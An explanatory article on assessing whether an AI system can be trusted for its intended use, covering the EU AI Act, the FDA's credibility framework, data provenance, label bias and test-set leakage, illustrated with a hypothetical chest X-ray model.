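# Assessing whether an AI system can be trusted for its intended use: purpose, data, subgroups, human override and logs

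## What does it mean to assess whether an AI system is trustworthy?

Assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy means examining whether people have good reason to rely on it for a particular task. The assessor may be the company that built the system, a customer, or an outside body such as a certifier. Organisations in finance, healthcare, insurance and the courts now use AI in decisions about individuals, who can seldom check the result. Since 2019, public bodies have written several frameworks for such assessments. The European Union has also made a form of assessment a legal duty for some systems, though that duty has not yet taken effect.

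### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. A clerk who accepts a system's recommendation without looking further trusts the system, whether or not it deserves that trust. A system is trustworthy if relying on it would be warranted, which depends on the system itself and the circumstances of its use. Researchers often conflate trust and trustworthiness. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, found that some scholars use "trustworthiness" for an objective attribute of the thing trusted and others use it for the impression that the trusting person has formed. Assessing trustworthiness means examining the attribute rather than the impression, which a survey of users would measure.

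People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which J. Tan and colleagues gave the chatbot ChatGPT simulated legal cases and found that its answers often led lay people to trust it too much. People may also ignore a system that would have helped them. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that only an accurate assessment lets people base their trust on sound expectations of what a system can and cannot do. On that view, an assessor should not try to raise trust, and a finding that makes users warier of a weak system is useful.

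### Starting from properties or starting from a use

One way to organise the work is to go property by property. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel advising the European Commission, published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. As McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, recount, the group set out seven principles:

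- human agency and oversight: the system supports people's decisions, and they can step in when they need to
- technical robustness and safety: it is dependable, withstands attacks and has a fallback plan
- privacy and data governance: it handles personal data lawfully, and people can find out who has access to them
- transparency: users can understand its decisions, and its makers document how it reaches them
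- fairness, which the group joined with diversity and non-discrimination: it is free of bias and open to everyone
- the well-being of society and the environment: its benefits reach beyond the people who use it
- accountability: auditors can examine it, and there is redress when it goes wrong

In July 2020, after a pilot, the group turned these into the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), a booklet of questions for organisations to ask themselves. An assessor using the list takes one heading at a time, asking, for example, whether anyone tested for bias, whether a user can follow how the system reached a decision, and whether an auditor could examine the system.

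A list like this gives engineers and lawyers a common vocabulary and keeps a team that thinks mostly about accuracy from forgetting privacy. Scoring a system against the list is harder. McCormack and Bendechache looked for criteria for scoring the seven principles, narrowing 971 papers to 63. Fairness had the most developed measures. For the other six, they could offer little more than starting points, and they reported significant barriers to any standard set of criteria. Mehrotra and colleagues criticize the research they reviewed for dwelling on technical attributes and neglecting the institutions and people around the system.

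Even with better metrics, a score on a property would also have no pass mark of its own. Levene, Adel and colleagues (2024) compare AI with ordinary software in *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory. A program that sorts numbers has one correct output for each input, so an error means a bug in the code. With an AI system, testers measure the proportion of correct decisions and accept that some will be wrong. Whether 95% is good enough depends on what happens to the people affected by the other 5%. Levene and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose metrics for the principles that matter to the application, which is a step towards the alternative approach.

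An assessor can start from an AI system's intended use, meaning the task, people, setting and conditions for which someone offers it, and then ask what evidence would justify relying on the system for that use. This makes questions about robustness, fairness and explainability more specific, because the assessor has to ask what the system should be robust against, between whom it should be fair and to whom it should be explained. The EU's AI Act, the 2024 law on AI systems, builds this approach into its definitions. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system's performance as its ability "to achieve its intended purpose", the Act's term for intended use, so performance can only be judged against a particular use.

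Suppose a model looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It flags 90% of the patients who have one and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition, it will flag 45 and miss five, and it will wrongly flag 95 others. One hospital uses the model to decide which images its radiologists read first. A radiologist still reads every image, so the five missed patients wait their ordinary turn and the false alarms briefly delay other patients. The model may well be good enough for that use. A second hospital wants to send home everyone the model does not flag, without a radiologist reading their X-rays. It would send home 860 people, five of them with a collapsed lung. The model has the same code, training data and error rates at both hospitals, and would get the same score on any measure of robustness or transparency.

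A weakness of the use-based approach is that the company offering the system normally writes the statement of use, and a narrow statement makes the assessment easy. EU law partly guards against this. The Act has a separate category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses outside the stated purpose that may well result from ordinary human behaviour. Similarly, an amendment to the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), doesn't rely only on the provider's intention when defining safety components. An AI component of a product counts as one if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people, whatever the provider intended. A property list is still useful as a final check for harms that nobody connected with the use, such as effects on the workforce.

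### The five parts of a use-based assessment

The assessment begins with purpose, a written statement of the intended use that is specific enough for a test to show the system falling short of it. The assessor then checks where the data came from and whether they resemble the patients and scanners described in the statement. Suitable data make it possible to measure performance for subgroups and in rare cases, since nobody can compute an error rate for a kind of patient who never appears in the test. Those results show where the system is likely to go wrong, which a radiologist needs to know to make sensible use of human override, the power to reject, change or stop what the system does. Logs depend on all of this, because an investigator reconstructing a past decision needs a record of what the system produced, under which conditions, and what the person then did about it.

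A mistake early in this order undermines the steps that follow. If the test images came from the wrong kind of hospital, even precise error rates for each age group are of little help to the hospital deciding whether to use the system. Later steps can also require earlier ones to be redone. If logs show that staff use the system for a purpose missing from the statement of use, the statement needs revising and the assessor has to start again from there.

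### Who holds the evidence

The provider and the deployer, as the AI Act calls them, share the work. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. In the X-ray example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that built the tool for its own wards would be both.

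Neither the software company nor the hospital can complete the assessment alone, because the company knows what went into the model, while the hospital knows its patients, its scanners and how long a radiologist has for each image.

A firm that gives someone else's system a new, high-risk purpose legally becomes the system's provider. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that nobody was to change the system into a high-risk one. Such an exclusion in the statement of use can therefore leave the new provider without the evidence it needs.

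Much of that evidence rests on data, and developers use three kinds. *Training data* are the examples from which the model learns. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit these examples. Developers use *validation data* to check the trained model and tune the settings it does not learn, such as how long to train. Validation data, which may be a part of the training set, also help developers notice overfitting, where a model matches the quirks of its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. *Test data* are used in an independent evaluation to confirm that the system performs as its developers expect before it goes on the market.

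The word "independent" is important in that last definition. If developers look at the test result, adjust the model and test again on the same examples, they are using the test set as validation data, and the score will overstate the model's performance. A more obvious fault is including the same examples in both the training set and the test set. Mehrotra and colleagues report that Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) list such overlap among the common pitfalls of evaluation, along with the lack of any validation set. An independent test set can still be irrelevant, for example if it comes from a hospital unlike the one where the system will be used.

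### From voluntary guidelines to law

The expert group's 2019 guidelines and 2020 assessment list were voluntary. The European Commission proposed a binding law in 2021. In January 2023, while negotiations continued, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework, which, like the guidelines, is voluntary. Levene and colleagues describe its four functions. Govern covers how an organisation handles risk as a whole. Map establishes the context in which the system will work, Measure uses that context to analyse and monitor the risks, and Manage directs resources to the most important ones. Under the NIST framework, too, the assessor therefore settles the context before measuring anything.

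The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification or the selection of job applicants. Others are products, or safety components of products, that are covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I and need a third-party check before sale. The X-ray software would be in this second group if EU medical device law requires such a check for it. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, record-keeping and human oversight.

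As of December 2026, the Act's high-risk duties do not yet bind anyone. Lawmakers had set 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, but the July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council said they did this because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

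Even after those dates, many systems will not have to meet the new requirements. If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

### What a harmonised standard does for a provider

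The Act's duties are general. Article 10, for instance, calls for data practices appropriate to the system's intended purpose, but lawmakers left standards bodies to work out what "appropriate" means in practice (Davis and Schmidt, 2025, *Standardised bias?*). Those bodies do this in documents called European harmonised standards. The Commission requests a standard, and one or more of three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) draft it. The Commission then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

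Publication of that reference gives the standard its legal effect. A provider who follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, so authorities must accept that the system meets the corresponding requirements unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission's Q&A, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. A provider may take another route, but must then prove conformity itself. Under Article 40, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements".

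Harmonised standards currently cover very little of the Act. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including dataset quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard to appear was EN 18286, on quality management, which applies to organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's announcement *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It has had the force of a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The others were still in development that month. A provider can therefore gain the presumption of conformity for its quality management, but it would have to argue from the text of the Act that its datasets, override arrangements and logs comply.

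Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, will not fill the gap. The European Commission considers that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management that the Act requires, so it asked for a separate European standard. McCormack and Bendechache, however, reported in 2024 that specialists regarded ISO/IEC 42001 as a key document for conformity with the Act.

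Some of the missing standards may be hard to write. Engineers can agree on what a log entry should contain, but deciding how large a difference in error rates between groups is tolerable is a political and moral question as well as a technical one, and the answer varies with the use. Davis and Schmidt doubt that standards bodies have the legitimacy to settle such questions on their own, or that the interested parties could reach a consensus. They think a standard on bias risks being either too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of systems it must cover. Outsiders also have trouble seeing how the drafters make these choices. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the drafting process more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

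## How is an intended use written down so that it can be tested?

A statement of intended use is testable if someone can describe, before testing begins, a result that would show the system falling short of it. "Supports clinicians in reading chest X-rays" is not testable, because almost anything the software did could count as support. A hospital that bought a product based on that statement would have no agreed criterion for when to complain or stop using it.

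Take the collapsed-lung software again, and suppose that a company sells it for emergency X-rays, to move suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's list. A full statement of intended use for this invented product might look like this:

| Part of the statement | Entry for the X-ray software |
|---|---|
| Task | Flag images with a suspected collapsed lung and move them to the top of the reading list |
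| Users | Hospital radiologists |
| People affected | Adults who have a chest X-ray as emergency patients |
| Setting | Hospitals that treat emergency patients |
| Inputs | Chest X-rays from fixed and portable machines |
| What happens to the output | It changes the reading order only; a radiologist still reads every image |
| Exclusions | Children; ruling out a collapsed lung; sending anyone home before a radiologist has read the image |
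| Required performance | Finds at least 90% of true cases and wrongly flags at most 10% of other images |

Without a limit on false alarms, software could flag every image, which would find every case but leave the reading order unchanged. "True case" also needs a definition, such as agreement between two radiologists who have not seen the software's output. The 90% is an overall figure, so software can reach it while missing many cases on portable machines. For example, if four in five cases come from fixed machines, software that finds 95% of those and only 70% of the cases on portable machines still reaches 90%. A hospital that uses portable machines for its sickest patients should ask for a separate minimum for those machines.

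*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a similar list for audits under the AI Act. The list includes what the system needs from its surroundings, such as particular sensors, response times and human oversight. For example, even if the X-ray software found every collapsed lung, it would not help if it took half an hour to process an image that a radiologist would normally open within twenty minutes. Ferrario puts the pass marks in a separate record, together with the metrics, the test data and the known limitations.

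### Three forms of statement

The AI Act's version of an intended use is the *intended purpose*, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The instructions for use, the technical documentation and the provider's "promotional or sales materials and statements" all count as evidence of that purpose. So if the X-ray company's manual limits the software to reordering the list, but its salespeople offer it as a way to clear patients without a radiologist, then clearing patients is part of the intended purpose and the company needs evidence for that use too.

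The intended purpose also determines whether a system is high-risk. For this reason, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, advise providers to describe unambiguously what a system does and to list the contexts in which they intend people to use it. The definition of intended purpose does not include a required level of performance, but Article 15 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions.

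The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term *context of use* for models that help produce evidence about a drug. Its draft guidance for drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), defines this as the model's specific role and scope in answering a particular question. The description covers what the model predicts, what people do with the prediction, and whether other evidence, such as an animal study or a laboratory test, helps answer the same question. The AI Act's definition does not mention other evidence, although such evidence can matter as much as the model's accuracy. For medical devices, which would include the X-ray software, US regulations use the older phrase "intended use".

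Aviation describes an intended use with an *operational design domain* (ODD), a format it took from automated driving. An ODD lists operating conditions and gives a range for each. For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, the list might include daylight, visibility above five kilometres, a distance of one to six kilometres from the runway, and an approach angle between two and four degrees. The aircraft can check most of these conditions automatically and warn its crew when it leaves the domain. An assessor can also compare test data against the ranges.

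Writing an ODD for the X-ray software would show that the table's "portable machines" entry is vague. The entry is partly a proxy for patients too ill to stand. A collapsed lung is harder to see when the patient is lying flat, so an engineer would list the patient's position as a separate condition. The software could also read the patient's age from the image file and reject a child's X-ray. But an ODD does not cover what people do with the output. Both hospitals in the earlier comparison, the one that reorders its list and the one that sends patients home, could operate within the same ODD. An assessor who borrows the ranges from aviation therefore still needs to ask the FDA's question about what the model decides and what else informs the decision.

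### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's draft guidance gives the most detailed of the three procedures for getting from a statement of use to a judgement about a model. It covers models whose output supports regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not drug discovery or office tasks such as drafting a submission. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* reports that the agency's drug centre dealt with more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023.

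The first step is to define the question the model will help to answer. The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical drug, Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although the results showed that some were at low risk. The company running the next trial wants a model to identify low-risk participants so they can go home. The question is therefore which participants do not need inpatient monitoring.

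In the second step, the company defines the context of use. The model will predict each participant's risk from laboratory values and characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, and sort people into low-risk and high-risk groups. The decision about who goes home will depend only on this grouping.

In the third step, the company rates the *model risk*, which is the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. The risk rises with each of two components, which the company rates separately. *Model influence* is how much the model contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be, given how likely that outcome is. For Drug A, the model risk is high because both components are high. The model's output alone determines the decision, and a participant wrongly sent home could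 have the reaction without proper treatment nearby.

In the FDA's second example, a manufacturer wants a camera system to check the fill level of every vial of Drug B, an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high again. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch before releasing it, so this time the model's influence is low and its risk is medium.

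How much a second check should lower the rating depends on which faults it can catch. If 1% of the vials in a large batch were underfilled, a random sample of 20 would have only an 18% chance of including any of them. The sample would be much better at revealing a fault that affected the whole batch. The FDA offers no formula for this and leaves the ratings to the judgement of experts at the company and the agency.

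In the fourth step the company writes a plan for establishing that the model is credible in its context of use. The higher the risk, the stricter the pass marks and the more the FDA may ask to see. For a high-risk model the plan would describe:

- the model itself, including its inputs, outputs and architecture, and why the company chose that approach
- the data used to build it, how people labelled them, and why they suit the context of use
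- the training, including any pre-trained model the developers started from
- the evaluation on independent test data, with a confidence interval for every performance estimate

The test data might come from a different clinical trial or health system, and the company should justify any overlap with the data used in development. If a person works with the model, the evaluation should cover how well the two perform together. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with the agency before they carry out the work.

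The company carries out the plan in the fifth step. In the sixth, it reports the results and any departures from the plan. Because the company set the pass mark beforehand, it would have to explain changing the mark after seeing a disappointing score.

The seventh step is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it is not, the company can:

- add other evidence, which lowers the model's influence
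- test more rigorously or add development data
- introduce controls that reduce the risk
- change the modelling approach
- reject or revise the context of use

The first option lets a weak model pass without being improved. With Drug A, for instance, a doctor might examine everyone in the low-risk group before they left. That is legitimate, because the use has changed and the doctor may catch some of the model's mistakes, but the company would need evidence that the doctor does so.

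The same reasoning applies to the X-ray software, although the FDA did not write the framework for such a product. The software's influence is large at both of the hospitals compared earlier, but the decision consequence is far higher at the one that sends patients home unseen. An assessor should therefore check the wording of the question before accepting any rating based on it.

The FDA still lists the framework as a draft and "not for implementation", and its prospects are unclear. Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed AI at the agency, has stepped down, and the chief AI officer and acting chief information officer have also left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, says AI remains a top priority, but *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the turnover has made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. The idea of a context of use has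 wider support. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency included a well-defined context of use among ten shared principles for AI in drug development.

### Misuse and drift

People will use a system in ways that its provider excluded. The AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers misuse that results from ordinary human behaviour or from predictable interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of such misuse as well as those of the intended purpose.

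The most likely misuse of the X-ray software is treating an unflagged image as an all-clear. A busy emergency doctor may see that the software has left an image in its usual place and conclude that the lung is fine. The doctor isn't deliberately breaking a rule and will usually be right. The provider can make the mistake less likely by showing a label such as "priority" on flagged images and nothing on the rest. It can then watch doctors use the software to see whether they still draw the wrong conclusion. A warning deep in the manual would be much less effective. The same mistake can occur in other software, for example if a bed-management program marks unflagged patients as ready to leave.

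A misuse that becomes routine amounts to a new use, often one that nobody decided on. CEE Legal Matters, a legal news outlet, gives a hypothetical case in which Microsoft's terms forbid customers to filter job applications with its assistant Copilot, but someone at a company starts screening CVs with it anyway. The outlet says this would change the assistant's intended purpose for that company. Because selecting job applicants is a high-risk use, the company could take on the legal duties of a provider. Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, says the provisions could prove a "massive time bomb", since companies might become providers without realising it. A company can also acquire these duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, or by substantially modifying one that remains high-risk.

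It is less clear whether a single employee who ignores company policy changes the purpose on the company's behalf. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes between companies. A deployer with good enough records can look for drift by comparing actual use with the statement of intended use. A draft standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability partly as the ability to verify from the logs that a system stayed within its intended purpose.

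### Can a provider escape scrutiny with a narrow statement?

If a provider's duties depend on the use it states, it has a reason to state as little as possible. It could forbid recruitment in its terms of service to avoid the high-risk requirements, but keep selling to recruiters. The X-ray company could drop portable machines from its statement after seeing poor results on them.

I would not treat the two cases alike.

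Excluding portable machines from the intended use is honest if the exclusion is prominent, because hospitals can then see where the software does not work, and the company loses sales as a result. If a company forbids recruitment in the written intended use but markets the system to recruiters, the system is still used for recruitment without being assessed for it.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, which address the recruitment case directly, it is not enough for a provider to exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or product positioning promote them. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system will count as high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

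A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft, human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so does not affect its classification. In the FDA's framework, a second source of evidence does lower the model risk, but the FDA is deciding how much evidence a model needs. The Commission is deciding whether the high-risk requirements apply at all, and human oversight is one of those requirements.

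These replies work well against a provider whose documents contradict each other, but less well against one that consistently excludes a use and whose customers ignore the exclusion. Responsibility may then pass to a customer that does not know it has become a provider and so assesses nothing. The guidelines are also a non-binding draft, and providers classify their own systems under the supervision of market surveillance authorities.

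### When does a changed system need a fresh assessment?

Providers retrain and update their systems, so an assessment may describe software that no longer exists. Under the AI Act, a system that has undergone a *substantial modification* counts legally as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. A substantial modification is a change made after the system went on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A recital gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of something that may affect compliance.

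If the X-ray company extended its software to children, it would clearly be changing the intended purpose. Ferrario describes a harder case, in which a hospital uses an AI system, licensed to twelve institutions, to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in many more older patients, and the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. The provider also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's own engineers make changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable. The provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

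Stable accuracy does not settle the dispute, because the original assessment covered more than accuracy. Ferrario's test is whether the system still has the same function, requirements and overall level of trustworthiness. By that test, the new fairness constraints and explanations make it a different system unless the provider had planned for them. To measure the overall level, Ferrario suggests combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities into one indicator, and reassessing the system when that indicator falls into a lower band. Using bands would prevent small fluctuations from setting off constant alarms. But a single indicator could also let better explanations hide a decline in safety, so an assessor would want a separate minimum score for any quality whose decline could injure someone.

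The main way to avoid repeated assessments is to plan changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance for AI-enabled medical devices, recommends a plan in three parts: the modifications the company intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan when the company applies to market the device, and the company can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each. For the X-ray software, a plan might allow retraining every three months on images from additional hospitals. It might also require the company to withhold any version that finds fewer than 90% of true cases on a fixed set of test images or raises too many false alarms.

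The AI Act has a similar exception for changes the provider settled in advance and included in the initial assessment. A vague plan would turn either exception into a loophole, since "improvements to the model" could cover almost anything. Ferrario warns that loosely specified procedures may tempt providers to use the ambiguity to avoid reassessment, but also considers it practically impossible to anticipate every permissible change, especially with generative systems. An assessor can hold a change plan to the same standard as the statement of use by asking which result would stop the release of a new version.

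Sometimes the system stays the same but its surroundings change. If a hospital replaces its portable X-ray machines, the software hasn't been modified, so there has been no substantial modification and no change control plan applies. But the new machines may produce images unlike those in the original test, and the software may then miss more cases. The FDA's draft for drugs recommends continued monitoring for this reason, with set triggers for retesting. Until someone at the hospital tests the software on images from the new machines, the 90% is known to hold only for the old ones.

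## Where did the data come from, and can that be checked?

The 90% in the X-ray company's statement of use means little until an assessor knows which images the company tested, who decided that each one showed a collapsed lung, and whether any were also in the training set. The answers should be in the data's *provenance*, the record of who collected and labelled the data, when, how and why, and any changes since.

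Article 10 of the AI Act will require much of this documentation for high-risk systems. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), a presentation by the convenor of the group drafting the European dataset standard, describes the practices that the article covers. These concern how the provider collected the data, where they came from, why any personal data were originally collected, and operations such as labelling and cleaning. The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". If developing a high-risk system involves no model training, these duties apply only to the test data.

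### What the record holds and how to check it

For the X-ray software, a provenance record and the checks on it might look like this:

| Entry | What the company records | What an assessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The hospitals and X-ray machines that supplied the images | Match a sample of images to the hospitals' archives |
| Dates | When hospital staff took each image | Compare with the dates in the image files and look for gaps |
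| Selection | The rules for including or dropping images, and how many images each rule removed | Apply the rules to one hospital's full list of emergency X-rays |
| Consent and licence | The legal basis for using the images, their original purpose and any licence terms | Read the agreements and check that they allow this use |
| Labelling | Who labelled the images, with what training and instructions, and how they settled disagreements | Have other radiologists label a sample without seeing the existing labels |
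| Cleaning | Every conversion, correction and deletion, with the code | Run the code on the raw files and compare the results |
| Versions | A fingerprint of each release, and which model used it | Recompute the fingerprint |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single pixel of an image changes the code, so an assessor can tell whether the files on the company's server are the ones the company used in the test.

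Selection rules can make a test easier without anyone altering an image. If the company dropped every image on which its radiologists disagreed, mostly clear-cut cases would remain, and the software would probably do worse in a hospital than in the test. So the record needs to include how many images each rule removed.

The record for a test set also needs to show who has had access to the set and every time someone used it to score a model. Without this information, an assessor can't rule out that the developers tuned the software to the test set.

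Nobody can trace every image in a large training set, so assessors check random samples. If one record in twenty is wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong record. If all 59 are correct, the assessor can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%, though it may not be zero.

Privacy measures can make it harder to check where the data came from. Hospitals usually remove names before they share images, and an outsider can then trace an image back to a patient only if the hospital has kept a key that links the image's code to that patient. If the company has no patient codes, it may not know which images show the same person.

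### Datasheets and what auditors have found

The best-known format for such a record is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They borrowed the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. The creators of a dataset answer a standard set of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, and who will maintain it. The questions also cover who paid for the dataset, whether the people in it consented, and which tasks it should not be used for.

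A datasheet is voluntary, and the people who fill it in are describing their own work. The datasheet also tends to get lost when others copy and combine the data. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found that widely used hosting sites omitted licence information for more than 70% of datasets and had licence error rates above 50%. A company relying on those sites for licence information could train a commercial product on data whose creators had forbidden commercial use.

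Lost documentation can undermine a test as well as a licence. In 2021, Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on models for detecting COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest images. Some public image collections had been assembled from other collections and republished under new names, so a developer who combined two of them might unknowingly include the same image twice. A popular set of images without COVID-19 came from children aged one to five. A model trained on those images and on images of adults with COVID-19 could score well by distinguishing children from adults. A datasheet that recorded the patients' ages would have revealed this problem before anyone trained a model.

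### Labels are part of the provenance

A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "collapsed lung" or "normal". People sometimes assign the wrong label, even in the datasets that researchers use to compare models. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten popular datasets. An assessor can find such errors by having experts relabel a sample.

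Relabelling does not help if the label is correct but measures the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented a case of this in an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. It scored patients using the previous year's insurance claims, but not race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

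The researchers obtained the scores of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015 and compared them with the patients' health records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes and anaemia, for example, in Black patients than in White patients with the same score.

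The cause was the label, because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average, so an accurate forecast of cost understated how ill they were. To explain the lower cost, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, the way doctors treat Black patients, and how much those patients trust doctors. In a simulation that removed the gap in health at equal scores, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

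An assessor who checked the predictions against the recorded costs would have found little wrong. Review by doctors made little difference to the share of Black patients among those who enrolled, which was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way and changed only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The last model was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model that predicted total cost. Cost would be the right label for an insurer setting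 next year's budget, but it was a poor one for deciding which patients needed a nurse.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, leaving the inputs and the training process unchanged, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They also began working together on better labels for later versions.

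The X-ray company could make a similar mistake by taking its labels from old radiology reports. These labels record only what the radiologist noticed, so a missed collapsed lung would be labelled normal, and software that found it would be marked as raising a false alarm. An assessor could compare a sample of the labels with a second source, such as CT scans taken soon afterwards, and check whether they disagree more often for some patients than for others.

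### When test data are not independent

Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during development, so the score no longer measures performance on new cases. Suppose the company's test set has 200 images of collapsed lungs, and 80 of them come from patients who also have images in the training set. The software detects the collapsed lung in 78 of those 80 images and in 104 of the other 120. Its overall score is 182 out of 200, or 91%, which is enough to pass, but its score on images from new patients is only 87%.

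Information from the test set can leak into training when the same patients appear in both, or when the data are processed before being split, for instance by filling in missing values with averages that include the test cases. Leakage can also come from an input that gives away the answer. Doctors treat many collapsed lungs by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is visible on later X-rays. A model that has learned to recognise the tube will do well in a test full of treated patients, but the emergency patients who need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet.

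Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, surveyed fields that had adopted machine learning and found 17 in which reviewers had reported leakage, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The reviews they collected include these:

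| Field | Papers reviewed | Papers with faults | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 171 | 156 | Inputs that give away the outcome, information from later dates, overlapping cases |
| Clinical epidemiology | 71 | 48 | Use of test data to choose the inputs |
| Radiology (2022 review) | 50 | 39 | No separate test set, among others |
| Computer security | 30 | 22 | No separate test set, among others |
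| Software engineering | 58 | 11 | Information from later dates |

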